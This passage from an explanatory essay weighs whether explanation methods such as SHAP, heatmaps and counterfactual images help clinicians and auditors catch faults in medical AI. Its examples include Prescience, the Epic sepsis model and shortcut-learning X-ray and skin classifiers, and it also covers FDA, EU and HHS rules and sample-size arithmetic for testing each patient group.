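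Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same image. In an example from Durak and colleagues, one method highlights a mass in the lung while another highlights the border of the image. They advise against choosing the explanation that fits the radiologist's opinion, since the check is meant to find cases where the model's reasons differ from the radiologist's. They suggest looking at the validation data and raising the problem with the vendor or the hospital's computing team.

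### A warning of low oxygen during surgery

Prescience, an early system built for this kind of use, predicts low blood oxygen during surgery. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes its development from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. The final study appeared in a journal in 2018. According to the University of Washington (2018), anaesthesiologists had told the developers that they were not satisfied with a prediction alone and wanted to know why.

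The model combines many decision trees and uses up to 3,905 features. For each prediction, the doctor sees the features that raised or lowered the risk most. In one example, a patient's odds of low oxygen in the next five minutes were 2.4 times the normal level. High body weight for height multiplied the odds by 1.9, small breaths by 1.4 and other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. A doctor cannot change a patient's weight during an operation but can adjust the ventilator, so the explanation can also help the doctor decide what to do.

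Five anaesthesiologists tested the system on recordings of past operations, with 198 predictions before surgery and 523 during it. Each doctor had help from Prescience for about half of the cases. The table gives the average AUC:

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any point, predicted before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes, predicted during surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

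The doctors did much better with help, but the test cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because no doctor received the prediction without one. Doctors using Prescience also did slightly worse than Prescience alone. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when doctors moved their estimates away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. This is a problem for the second view, because the main benefit it claims for explanations is that clinicians will know when to overrule a model. However, the test cases came from the same two hospitals as the training data, so there may have been few patients for whom overruling the model would have helped.

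The study also contains an example of each fault that the bedside check looks for. Before using the system, anaesthesiologists named lung disease and asthma among the most important risk factors before surgery, but the hospitals' data captured both poorly and neither ranked as important in the model. A patient's hospital strongly influenced the predictions made before surgery, probably because one of the two hospitals treated many trauma patients. High oxygen delivery raised the predicted risk, possibly because doctors give more oxygen to patients who are already in danger. The researchers found these patterns by studying the model across many operations and asking doctors for their own lists of risk factors, which gave them more evidence than a doctor would have when looking at one patient.

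Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in their field and that hospitals still rarely use such models at the bedside.

### A recent test in a sleep clinic

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison that the Prescience study lacked. Eight sleep professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in recordings of brain activity and other signals. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, or with predictions and explanations. For each predicted arousal, the explanation highlighted the signals from the surrounding minute that had contributed most. In some sessions participants used the AI from the start, and in others they used it to check their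 scoring after they had finished.

When the professionals used the AI as a quality check, explanations improved their performance on individual arousals by a median of about 30% compared with predictions alone. This supports the first step of the bedside check, in which clinicians form a judgement before they see the model's prediction. But the quality check took longer, and most participants preferred the AI's help from the start.

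The 30% gain is weaker evidence that clinicians can catch a model's mistakes. Kraft and colleagues measured it against the same clinical standard they used to train the AI, so participants could do well by agreeing with the AI more often. The version with explanations also displayed the model's confidence and decision threshold, which may account for part of the improvement. Like Grad-CAM, it showed only positive contributions, so participants could not see which signals had lowered the model's score.

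### A defence of imperfect explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept Rudin's point that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argue that such explanations can still be useful.

Their most direct evidence comes from two randomised experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, radiologists judged whether lung lesions were visible on chest X-rays. One group received only the AI's score, and the other received the same score with a heatmap. The other experiment used the same design with factory workers looking for defective electronic products.

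According to Hatherley and colleagues, the radiologists with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those without. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The second view predicts this behaviour, and since both groups saw the score, the heatmap is the likely cause. But the heatmaps may have helped mainly by showing radiologists where to look for a lesion. A heatmap can do that without revealing a shortcut or a fault that affects one patient group.

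Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often cannot describe how they reached a judgement, yet patients and colleagues rely on their explanations. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. The comparison is fair when an explanation is meant to justify a decision, since a surgeon can give good reasons for an operation even if the decision began as a hunch. It is less convincing when the clinician is looking for a fault. If a model relies on a chest drain and the heatmap highlights the lung, the heatmap may support the diagnosis, but it hides the reason the model will fail on a patient without a drain.

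Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a footnote about a manager who rejects a proposal, blaming the budget but really fearing a loss of influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but it is a poor guide to what the manager would do if more money arrived. Similarly, an explanation that gives a sensible but false reason for a prediction is a poor guide to what the model will do with a different kind of patient.

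Hatherley and colleagues reply that a simplified account can still help people predict how a system will behave. Scientists use idealised models that are literally false, and in a 2021 experiment they cite, explanations helped people predict how an AI model's output would change when its inputs changed. A doctor with this kind of practical understanding can judge how much weight to give a prediction. Hatherley and colleagues would also give clinicians information about the training data, the system's reliability and its known weaknesses.

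Explanations can encourage overreliance, but Hatherley and colleagues believe that better design can reduce this. The software could make doctors record their own judgement before they see the prediction, or make them wait 30 seconds for it. It could also show several explanations or recommendations, so that doctors have to think about which one is right.

Hatherley and colleagues concede that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on a misleading correlation, but defend them on the grounds that they can still improve accuracy. That may justify showing the explanations to clinicians, but it doesn't justify relying on them to protect a patient group, because average accuracy can rise while the errors in a small group remain.

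### What regulators expect clinicians to check

American law makes a clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of the test for whether software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, rather than rely primarily on the software.

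The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. This guidance replaced a version issued on 6 January, which, as the law firm behind Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, had replaced one from 2022. To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

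- state who should use the software and for which patients
- list the inputs and explain why they are relevant
- describe in plain language how the software works and what data it relies on, so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their own patients
- report test results, including any patient groups in which the software is untested or its performance varies widely
- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

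The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. SHAP or LIME might help with this, but the guidance does not require either. Neither would supply the information about data and testing. The guidance is not binding, so developers can choose another way to meet the criterion.

The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion because users are unlikely to have enough time for this review. It also warns that time pressure worsens automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from the criterion about recommendations to the one about independent review, according to the National Law Review, so it now treats lack of time mainly as an obstacle to checking.

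For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for certain software that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the rules would apply. Prescience would probably fail the test because it analyses continuous signals and its five-minute warning leaves little time for review. Software that analyses X-rays is still a device, even if it explains its output well.

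Under the American test, the clinician's own review therefore replaces the FDA's device oversight for exempt software. If clinicians cannot detect a fault that affects one patient group, there may be no regulator to catch it.

The European Union's AI Act also expects people to check AI output, but as a duty for high-risk systems rather than a route to exemption. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system.

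These duties do not apply yet. According to Durak and colleagues, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. They also note that the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not cover medical devices. A manufacturer may therefore be able to meet the European requirements with clear instructions and workable oversight, without giving the doctor a SHAP chart or heatmap for each patient.

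## The third view: rely on testing in each patient group, not on explanations

Supporters of the third view would judge a medical AI as regulators judge a drug, by its results in the patients it will be used on. They doubt that clinicians can tell from explanations that a system fails in a particular patient group, and they worry that a convincing explanation makes a wrong prediction harder to reject. They would measure errors separately in each group and withhold the system from groups where it does badly or has not been tested.

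### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make the AI's decisions transparent or reduce bias.

One premise is that an explanation often leaves out what the clinician needs to know. A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered, but not which feature there the model used. If the heatmap highlights the heart, the model may have relied on the heart's size or on a pacemaker. The radiologist has to guess which, and is likely to guess the medically sensible answer.

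The other premise is that explanation methods sometimes fail, and a doctor looking at the explanation for one patient cannot tell from the screen whether it is wrong. Developers can still learn something from a method that is usually right, because they study thousands of explanations.

The point about heatmaps is weaker for data in a table. An explanation that shows asthma lowering a patient's risk names the input and the direction of its effect, so the doctor has little to guess. The point about hidden failures applies to tables too, but how much it matters depends on how often the methods fail. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven criticisms of explainable AI and find none decisive. The experiment in which radiologists did better with heatmaps suggests that an incomplete explanation can still help on average.

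### A second model's reasons

*Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) objects to post hoc explanations because they come from a different model than the prediction does. A complex model makes the prediction, and a second, simpler model is trained to imitate its outputs and provides the explanation the doctor reads. As Rudin also argues, the second model cannot match the first perfectly, so the reasons it gives are not necessarily the reasons for the prediction. The paper calls the result "ersatz understanding", a false sense of knowing how the system works.

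This describes LIME well, since LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions, but it describes SHAP less well. SHAP's shares add up exactly to the difference between the starting risk and the prediction, so the explanation matches the output for that patient.

But SHAP can still mislead a doctor about other patients. In the earlier example, the model predicted 20% with lactate alone and 14% with age alone. Another model might start at the same 10% and reach the same 30% with both inputs, but predict 23% with lactate alone and 17% with age alone. SHAP would still give lactate 13 points and age 7. The explanations for this patient would be identical, but the two models' predictions for a patient with the same lactate and a typical age would differ by three points. So Babic and colleagues' conclusion partly holds for SHAP, even though SHAP doesn't work the way they describe.

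They also object that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to say why. They add that if regulators approved only models that a simple explanation could match closely, developers might have to give up accuracy on images and genetic data, where complex models do best.

Babic and colleagues still favor readable models for some decisions. If a hospital used predicted kidney damage to decide who got one of a few dialysis machines, they would prefer a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because the hospital owes patients a clear account of how it chose. For a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they think accuracy matters more.

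They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model predicts. A doctor could rerun the pneumonia model with asthma switched off and see the predicted risk rise. This would reveal the same fault that an explanation would, using the model's own predictions instead of an imitation of the model.

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium steadies mood. But they had good evidence that both drugs helped patients, and supporters of the third view think the same kind of evidence is enough for software.

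They also point out that doctors and researchers have harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they thought this would stop cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them got lung cancer and died than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had a plausible theory behind it.

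Doctors usually haven't read the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Babic and colleagues say it is enough for them to know that the FDA and other experts have examined the drug, and they think trust in a medical AI could work the same way. At present, that trust would have less evidence behind it. They note that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

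The comparison with drugs is weakest where it assumes that results carry over from one place to another. A pill contains the same drug in Michigan and Atlanta, but a model's inputs depend on local scanners, laboratory tests and record-keeping. The current Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds in those two places to catch the same share of cases. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that a model's opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines efforts to make the model work beyond the patients it was tested on or to help clinicians and software decide well together. A good test result shows that a model worked at the hospitals in the test, but if nobody knows why it worked, it is hard to predict whether it will work at the next one.

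The asthma case is harder for this view. Its supporters reply that the pneumonia model had correctly learned a patient's risk of dying *given the usual care*, and that the error would have been to use that risk to decide who needed care. They conclude that developers should test a model for the exact decision it will support, and that hospitals should use it only for that decision.

Testing in each patient group is a good answer, but a check against old records would not be enough, because it would have shown the model doing well on asthmatics. Someone would have to run a trial in which the model influenced admissions and compare deaths with those under ordinary care. The trial would reveal the fault only if it included enough asthmatics, and only after some had gone home without treatment. The researchers who read the asthma rule found the same fault without putting any patient at risk.

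### How to test a model group by group

A group test has five steps:

1. The testers list the groups before they see any results, so that they cannot leave out the embarrassing ones. The list might include age bands, sex, skin tone, common second illnesses, hospital and type of scanner.
2. They measure sensitivity, specificity and calibration in each group and report a margin of error for each figure.
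3. They search by computer for other groups with poor results.
4. They test any group that the search finds on new patients.
5. They repeat the test at each hospital that adopts the model, and again after any important change in equipment, patients or software.

The 2026 audit of chest X-ray models by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues found significant differences between race groups in false alarm rates but not in AUC, so a comparison by AUC alone would have passed every model. At the median gap in one of the two hospitals, 1,000 clear X-rays from one group would produce 120 more false alarms than 1,000 from the other. The audit measured this gap without explaining any predictions.

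Calibration also needs a separate check in each group. If a model predicts 100 cases among 1,000 patients over 85 but 150 of those patients have the disease, it has underestimated the group's risk by a third.

Computer searches work differently for tables and images. For a table, the software can calculate the error rate for every combination of two or three traits, or train a small decision tree to predict which patients the model gets wrong. The tree's branches describe the groups with many errors, such as "over 80 and on dialysis". An X-ray often comes with few recorded traits, so the software clusters images that the network represents similarly and finds the clusters with the most errors. A radiologist then has to work out what the images in those clusters have in common.

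Searches also produce false leads. Twenty yes-or-no traits define 40 groups by one trait and 760 by two. If the testers flag every group with a result so bad that it would occur by chance only 5% of the time, they should expect about 40 false leads even if the model works equally well for everyone. Testing those groups again on new patients would leave about two, which is why the fourth step is necessary.

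### A test that exposed a product in use

In the best-known external validation of a medical AI, published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

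Explanations would probably not have revealed this. A doctor who receives an alert can check the reasons for it, but a patient whom the model misses triggers no alert, so nothing prompts the doctor to check. The explanations could have listed fever and a fast pulse for every alert without indicating that the model had missed other patients. To count the misses, someone has to look up what happened to every patient, including those who triggered no alert.

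Epic has since updated the model, which did much better in the 2026 validation. Tuning to each site's records probably accounts for some of the improvement, and results still varied between the four health systems. This history supports the third view because testing exposed a fault that hospitals had missed in daily use, and the variation between sites shows why one good result is not enough. But both studies report figures for all patients together, and a group test would need the same figures for each group.

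### What American law asks about groups

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost all American hospitals. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Hospitals must take steps to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools.

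Section 92.210, the provision on decision support tools, is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, but the rest of the rule remains in effect (Federal Register, 2026).

However, the duty is narrower than a requirement to test each patient group. It requires hospitals to look for tools whose inputs measure a protected trait. A chest X-ray model that receives only the image may have no such input, yet still produce more false alarms for one race. The law also lists few of the groups that matter medically. For example, it does not list patients at a different hospital, and it covers patients with asthma only if their asthma counts as a disability.

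Enforcement is also moving away from unequal results. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. A model that works poorly for a group usually has a disparate impact, since its developers rarely mean it to fail. HHS will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so it does not repeal section 92.210.

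Hospitals will also lose a source of information about the models they buy. American rules have required developers of certified health record software to supply a label, often called a model card, with the predictive tools they include. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that this requirement covers AI. The label includes details about the patients in the training data and the results of outside tests, so a hospital could use it to see, for example, that a model was trained on data from very few children.

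A final rule of October 2026 removes this requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of such tools, from 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the government did this partly because developers reported little engagement from clinical users. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the government had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change.

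Under the third view, a label is mainly useful to the people who decide whether to buy a model and which groups to test, though busy doctors may well ignore it. Developers no longer have to supply one, so those people will have to get the information through contracts, or from developers who follow the FDA's non-binding advice on letting clinicians review a recommendation. The hospital still has a duty to look for discrimination, which a label would help it do.

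### Groups too small to test

The main difficulty for the third view is the number of patients a group test needs. Suppose a hospital expects a model to catch 80% of cases in a group and wants to measure this to within 5 percentage points. The standard formula is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of patients with the disease, p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, n is 246.

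All 246 patients must belong to the group and have the disease. If 5% of the group has the disease, the hospital needs about 4,920 patients from the group. If the group makes up 2% of all patients, it needs about 246,000 patients in total. A hospital with 40,000 stays a year would take about six years to see that many, and by then it would probably have changed the model, the laboratory tests or both.

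| What the hospital measures | Patients who count | Members of the group | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80%, within 5 points | 246 with the disease | 4,920 | 246,000 |
| Sensitivity of 80%, within 10 points | 62 with the disease | 1,240 | 62,000 |
| Specificity of 80%, within 5 points | 246 without the disease | 259 | 12,950 |

False alarm rates are much easier to measure than rates of missed cases, because most patients do not have the disease. An audit of a small group may therefore give a precise false alarm rate but a very imprecise rate of missed cases, which are often the more dangerous error. Measuring performance for combinations of traits takes even more patients. If one in ten members of the group also has asthma, measuring sensitivity in those patients to within 5 points takes about 2.5 million patients.

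Supporters of the third view have several ways to reduce these numbers. Testers need fewer patients to detect a severe failure. If the model catches only 60% of cases in the group, 62 patients with the disease would give a range of about 48% to 72%, which is entirely below 80%. Testers can also search old records for patients in the group who had the disease, instead of waiting for new ones. They still have to find 246 of them, but they can run the model on those patients alone.

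Hospitals can also pool their patients. Ten hospitals of the same size would see 246,000 patients in about seven months. But the pooled figure would be an average across hospitals, so it could hide a hospital where the model fails the group, just as a figure for all patients can hide the model's failure in one group.

When there are still too few patients to test the model on a group, a hospital can withhold it from that group for lack of evidence. This is consistent with relying on testing, but it may deny a useful tool to the people researchers have studied least. A doctor who wants to use the model on such a patient anyway has no test results for the group to guide the decision.

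### Can explanations suggest which groups to test?

Supporters of explanations reply that an odd explanation can raise suspicion from a single patient. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk can question the prediction without data from 246 asthmatics. The testers could then use their limited data to check asthmatics instead of 800 possible groups.

Supporters of testing reply that automated searches also suggest groups to check, and that these searches start from the model's actual errors. Explanations are a less direct guide, since one may look odd when the prediction is right or sensible when it is wrong. Automated searches also check combinations of traits that doctors might not think of.

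But searches need enough patients in a group for its error rate to stand out, so they work poorly for the same small groups as the tests they are supposed to guide. They also depend on the recorded outcomes. The pneumonia records showed asthmatics surviving, as the model predicted, so a search for errors would have had no basis for flagging them. An explanation could have flagged them if it correctly showed how the model used asthma.

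Requiring tests is compatible with using explanations for this purpose. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, calls for outside testing, attention to results in patient groups, and studies of whether explanations help people detect errors. Ghassemi objects mainly to using explanations to guide decisions about individual patients, but in a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, recommended using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

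## The fourth view: let auditors use explanations before the system is released

Supporters of the fourth view would give explanations to a team of engineers and physicians who examine a medical AI before any hospital uses it. The team reads the explanations to find possible faults, then runs experiments to check whether those faults are real. A clinician treating one patient rarely has the time or the tools to do this.

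### Why auditors are better placed than clinicians

Suppose a heatmap highlights the corner of one patient's X-ray. A doctor with only that X-ray cannot tell whether the heatmap is right, but an auditor can look at heatmaps for 1,000 X-rays. If 300 of them highlight the corner, and nearly all of those come from one hospital, the model may well be using a mark the hospital adds to its images.

A misleading explanation also does less harm in an audit than at the bedside, because it might waste a day of the audit team's work rather than lead a doctor to treat a patient wrongly.

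The work also takes a combination of skills that few people have. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues point out in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that explaining even one prediction from a skin-lesion model requires both technical knowledge of AI and expertise in dermatology.

An audit can include patients the model misses, even if they trigger no alert in daily use. When auditors find a fault, the developer can correct it for all future patients, whereas a doctor who overrules a prediction protects only that patient.

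### How an audit works

An audit has five steps:

1. The team collects explanations for many cases.
2. Software sorts them into clusters of similar explanations.
3. Physicians look at the cases in each cluster and name what they have in common, such as a chest drain.
4. Engineers change that feature in the images or data, leave everything else alone, and see whether the predictions change.
5. If the model relies on a feature that it should not use, the developer retrains the model, restricts its use or withdraws it.

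For the second step, the software needs a measure of how alike two explanations are. A common choice is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here a and b are lists of numbers that describe two heatmaps. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the heat on the lung and the heat on a chest drain. Two X-rays with values (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.99. An X-ray with values (0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of only 0.23 to the first, so the software would put it in a different cluster. Real heatmaps have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

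A cluster shows only that some explanations look alike, and the physicians' name for it is a guess. The fourth step tests that guess by changing the feature it names. This is easy with data in a table, such as switching off asthma in the pneumonia model. It is harder with images because it is difficult to change one feature without disturbing others.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

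In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both sites had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sites, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

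Much of the network's 0.931 AUC came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861. When the hospitals were tested separately, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The team then trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token was not necessary, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 heatmap squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

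These heatmaps showed that an X-ray reveals where it was taken, but not that the pneumonia network used this information. For that, the team ran an experiment. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how common pneumonia was at each:

| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
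| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did at those hospitals and the worse it did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what we would expect if the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

### COVID-19 models that read the labels

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined the kind of model many researchers built early in the pandemic (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). Developers had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. To reproduce this, the team combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 X-rays from NIH. The resulting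 models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. To test the markers, the team swapped them between COVID-19 and other X-rays. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the others lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models were using the patient's position.

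The audit also exposed a weakness in external validation. Patient position differed between COVID-19 and other X-rays in the Spanish data too, so some of the model's remaining accuracy there may have come from the same shortcut. An external test would have counted those predictions as correct. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee conclude that external testing alone may not be enough to detect a faulty model.

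Neither this audit nor the pneumonia study shows explanations stopping a dangerous product before release, because both teams trained their own models for research. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

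### Skin models and generated images

A heatmap works best when the important feature is in one place. It is much less useful for skin lesions, where the prediction may depend on the colour of the whole photograph or the texture of the surrounding skin. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images, which are copies of a picture altered to change the model's prediction. If a model classifies a mole as malignant in the original photograph but benign in a copy with paler surrounding skin, the surrounding skin probably affects the prediction.

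The team audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were smartphone apps, and the others came from or imitated well-known research models. For each classifier, the team trained generative models to produce two realistic versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not affect the prediction.

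Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs, without knowing which copy was which. For each pair, they said which copy looked more like melanoma and described in their own words every difference they saw. The most common difference was a darker lesion, which almost always made the classifiers' prediction more malignant, as it would a dermatologist's. But the classifiers also responded to features with little or no established medical meaning, such as hair, skin texture and a pink tint across the whole picture.

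The team tested the effect of the pink tint directly, using software to change the images' colour and nothing else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images and ran the classifiers again. As the dermatologists' observations had suggested, a research model called DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while an app called Scanoma rated them as more malignant. The largest average shift was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. Different lighting or a different camera could therefore change a diagnosis.

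Darker surrounding skin shifted the classifiers' predictions toward malignant, which is the most important finding for patient groups. This effect appeared most often with a classifier trained only on images of light skin. Nobody had asked the dermatologists to look for bias by skin tone. However, the generated images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. Either would be a concern, because many cameras reproduce light skin more accurately than dark skin.

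Scanoma matched the dermatologists most often on which copy looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate. This result also counts against judging a model by how sensible its reasons look.

Generated images have their own weakness because a second network makes them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a change in the picture may reflect the classifier, what the generator learned to produce as normal, or a flaw in the procedure. It proposes a method without a generator, arguing that auditors need the image closest to the original that changes the prediction, rather than the most realistic one. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell generated images of the retina from real ones. Such realism makes an image plausible, but auditors still need a test like the colour shift to find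 out whether it is faithful to the classifier.

Physicians must also be careful about calling an unfamiliar feature a fault, because it may be a medical signal that experts do not yet know. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) hope that explanations will reveal such signals.

### Searching for concepts inside the network

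In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extended Reveal2Revise, a framework that covers every step from finding a shortcut to removing it. They applied it to four tasks: detecting melanoma, gut abnormalities and enlarged hearts in images, and heart disease in electrocardiograms.

To find unusual behaviour, the framework can cluster either the explanations for different patients or the parts of the network that affect predictions in similar ways. When the team clustered ordinary heatmaps from the melanoma model, images containing rulers were scattered among the others, because a ruler can lie anywhere in a picture. When they clustered explanations taken from a layer inside the network, the ruler images formed a group. In the chest X-ray model, clustering the heatmaps clearly revealed an artificial increase in brightness, but clustering parts of the network did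 not.

Once physicians have named a feature, the software can search for it in other images. It takes examples with and without the feature and finds a direction in the network's internal values that separates them. Each new image then gets a score:

s = Σ hᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is how strongly unit i of the network responds to the image, and hᵢ is that unit's weight in the direction. Suppose the direction for "ruler" has weights of 0.8 and 0.6. An image with responses of 5 and 4 scores 6.4, and one with responses of 1 and 2 scores 2.0, so a person would check the first image for a ruler before checking the second. The person corrects any mistakes, and the software then recalculates the direction. The team used this method to find rulers and pacemakers in images that nobody had labelled as containing them.

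The developer can then train the network to ignore the feature, or remove its direction from the network's calculations. To measure the effect, the team first planted a shortcut in the images of one diagnosis, then later added the same feature to test images of every diagnosis. All the repair methods made the models more accurate on these altered images. With one of the methods, which adjusts the network only for images that seem to contain the feature, the results were:

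| Task and planted shortcut | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, black circle around the lesion | 87% | 60% |
| Gut abnormalities, timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Enlarged heart, brighter X-ray | 81% | 76% |

The repair mostly fixed two of the models, but the melanoma model was still much less accurate when the circle was present, so developers have to repeat the test after a repair. Repairs can also do harm. Pahde and colleagues note that a melanoma model may represent the colours of a dangerous lesion and skin tone in overlapping ways, so removing one might damage the other.

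### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

Even a careful team can be wrong about what a model does. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heatmap is only a measurement. They define an explanation as a plain-language statement that predicts the model's output, so an experiment can prove it wrong.

They tested an explanation of a model that estimates risk from microscope images of bowel cancer, basing it on the findings of the model's developers. On a large image of tissue, they moved a small window step by step so that it took in more of one feature, and watched the score:

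- The explanation implied that healthy glands would lower the risk score. The score rose.
- It predicted that immune cells would also lower the score. The score rose in the example tested, although it was low in many other places with immune cells.
- It predicted that fat cells mixed with tumour cells would raise the score. The score rose, and did so consistently elsewhere.

The gland result suggests that the model might overestimate the danger for patients whose samples contain little tumour and a lot of healthy tissue. Nobody reading the original explanation would have expected this.

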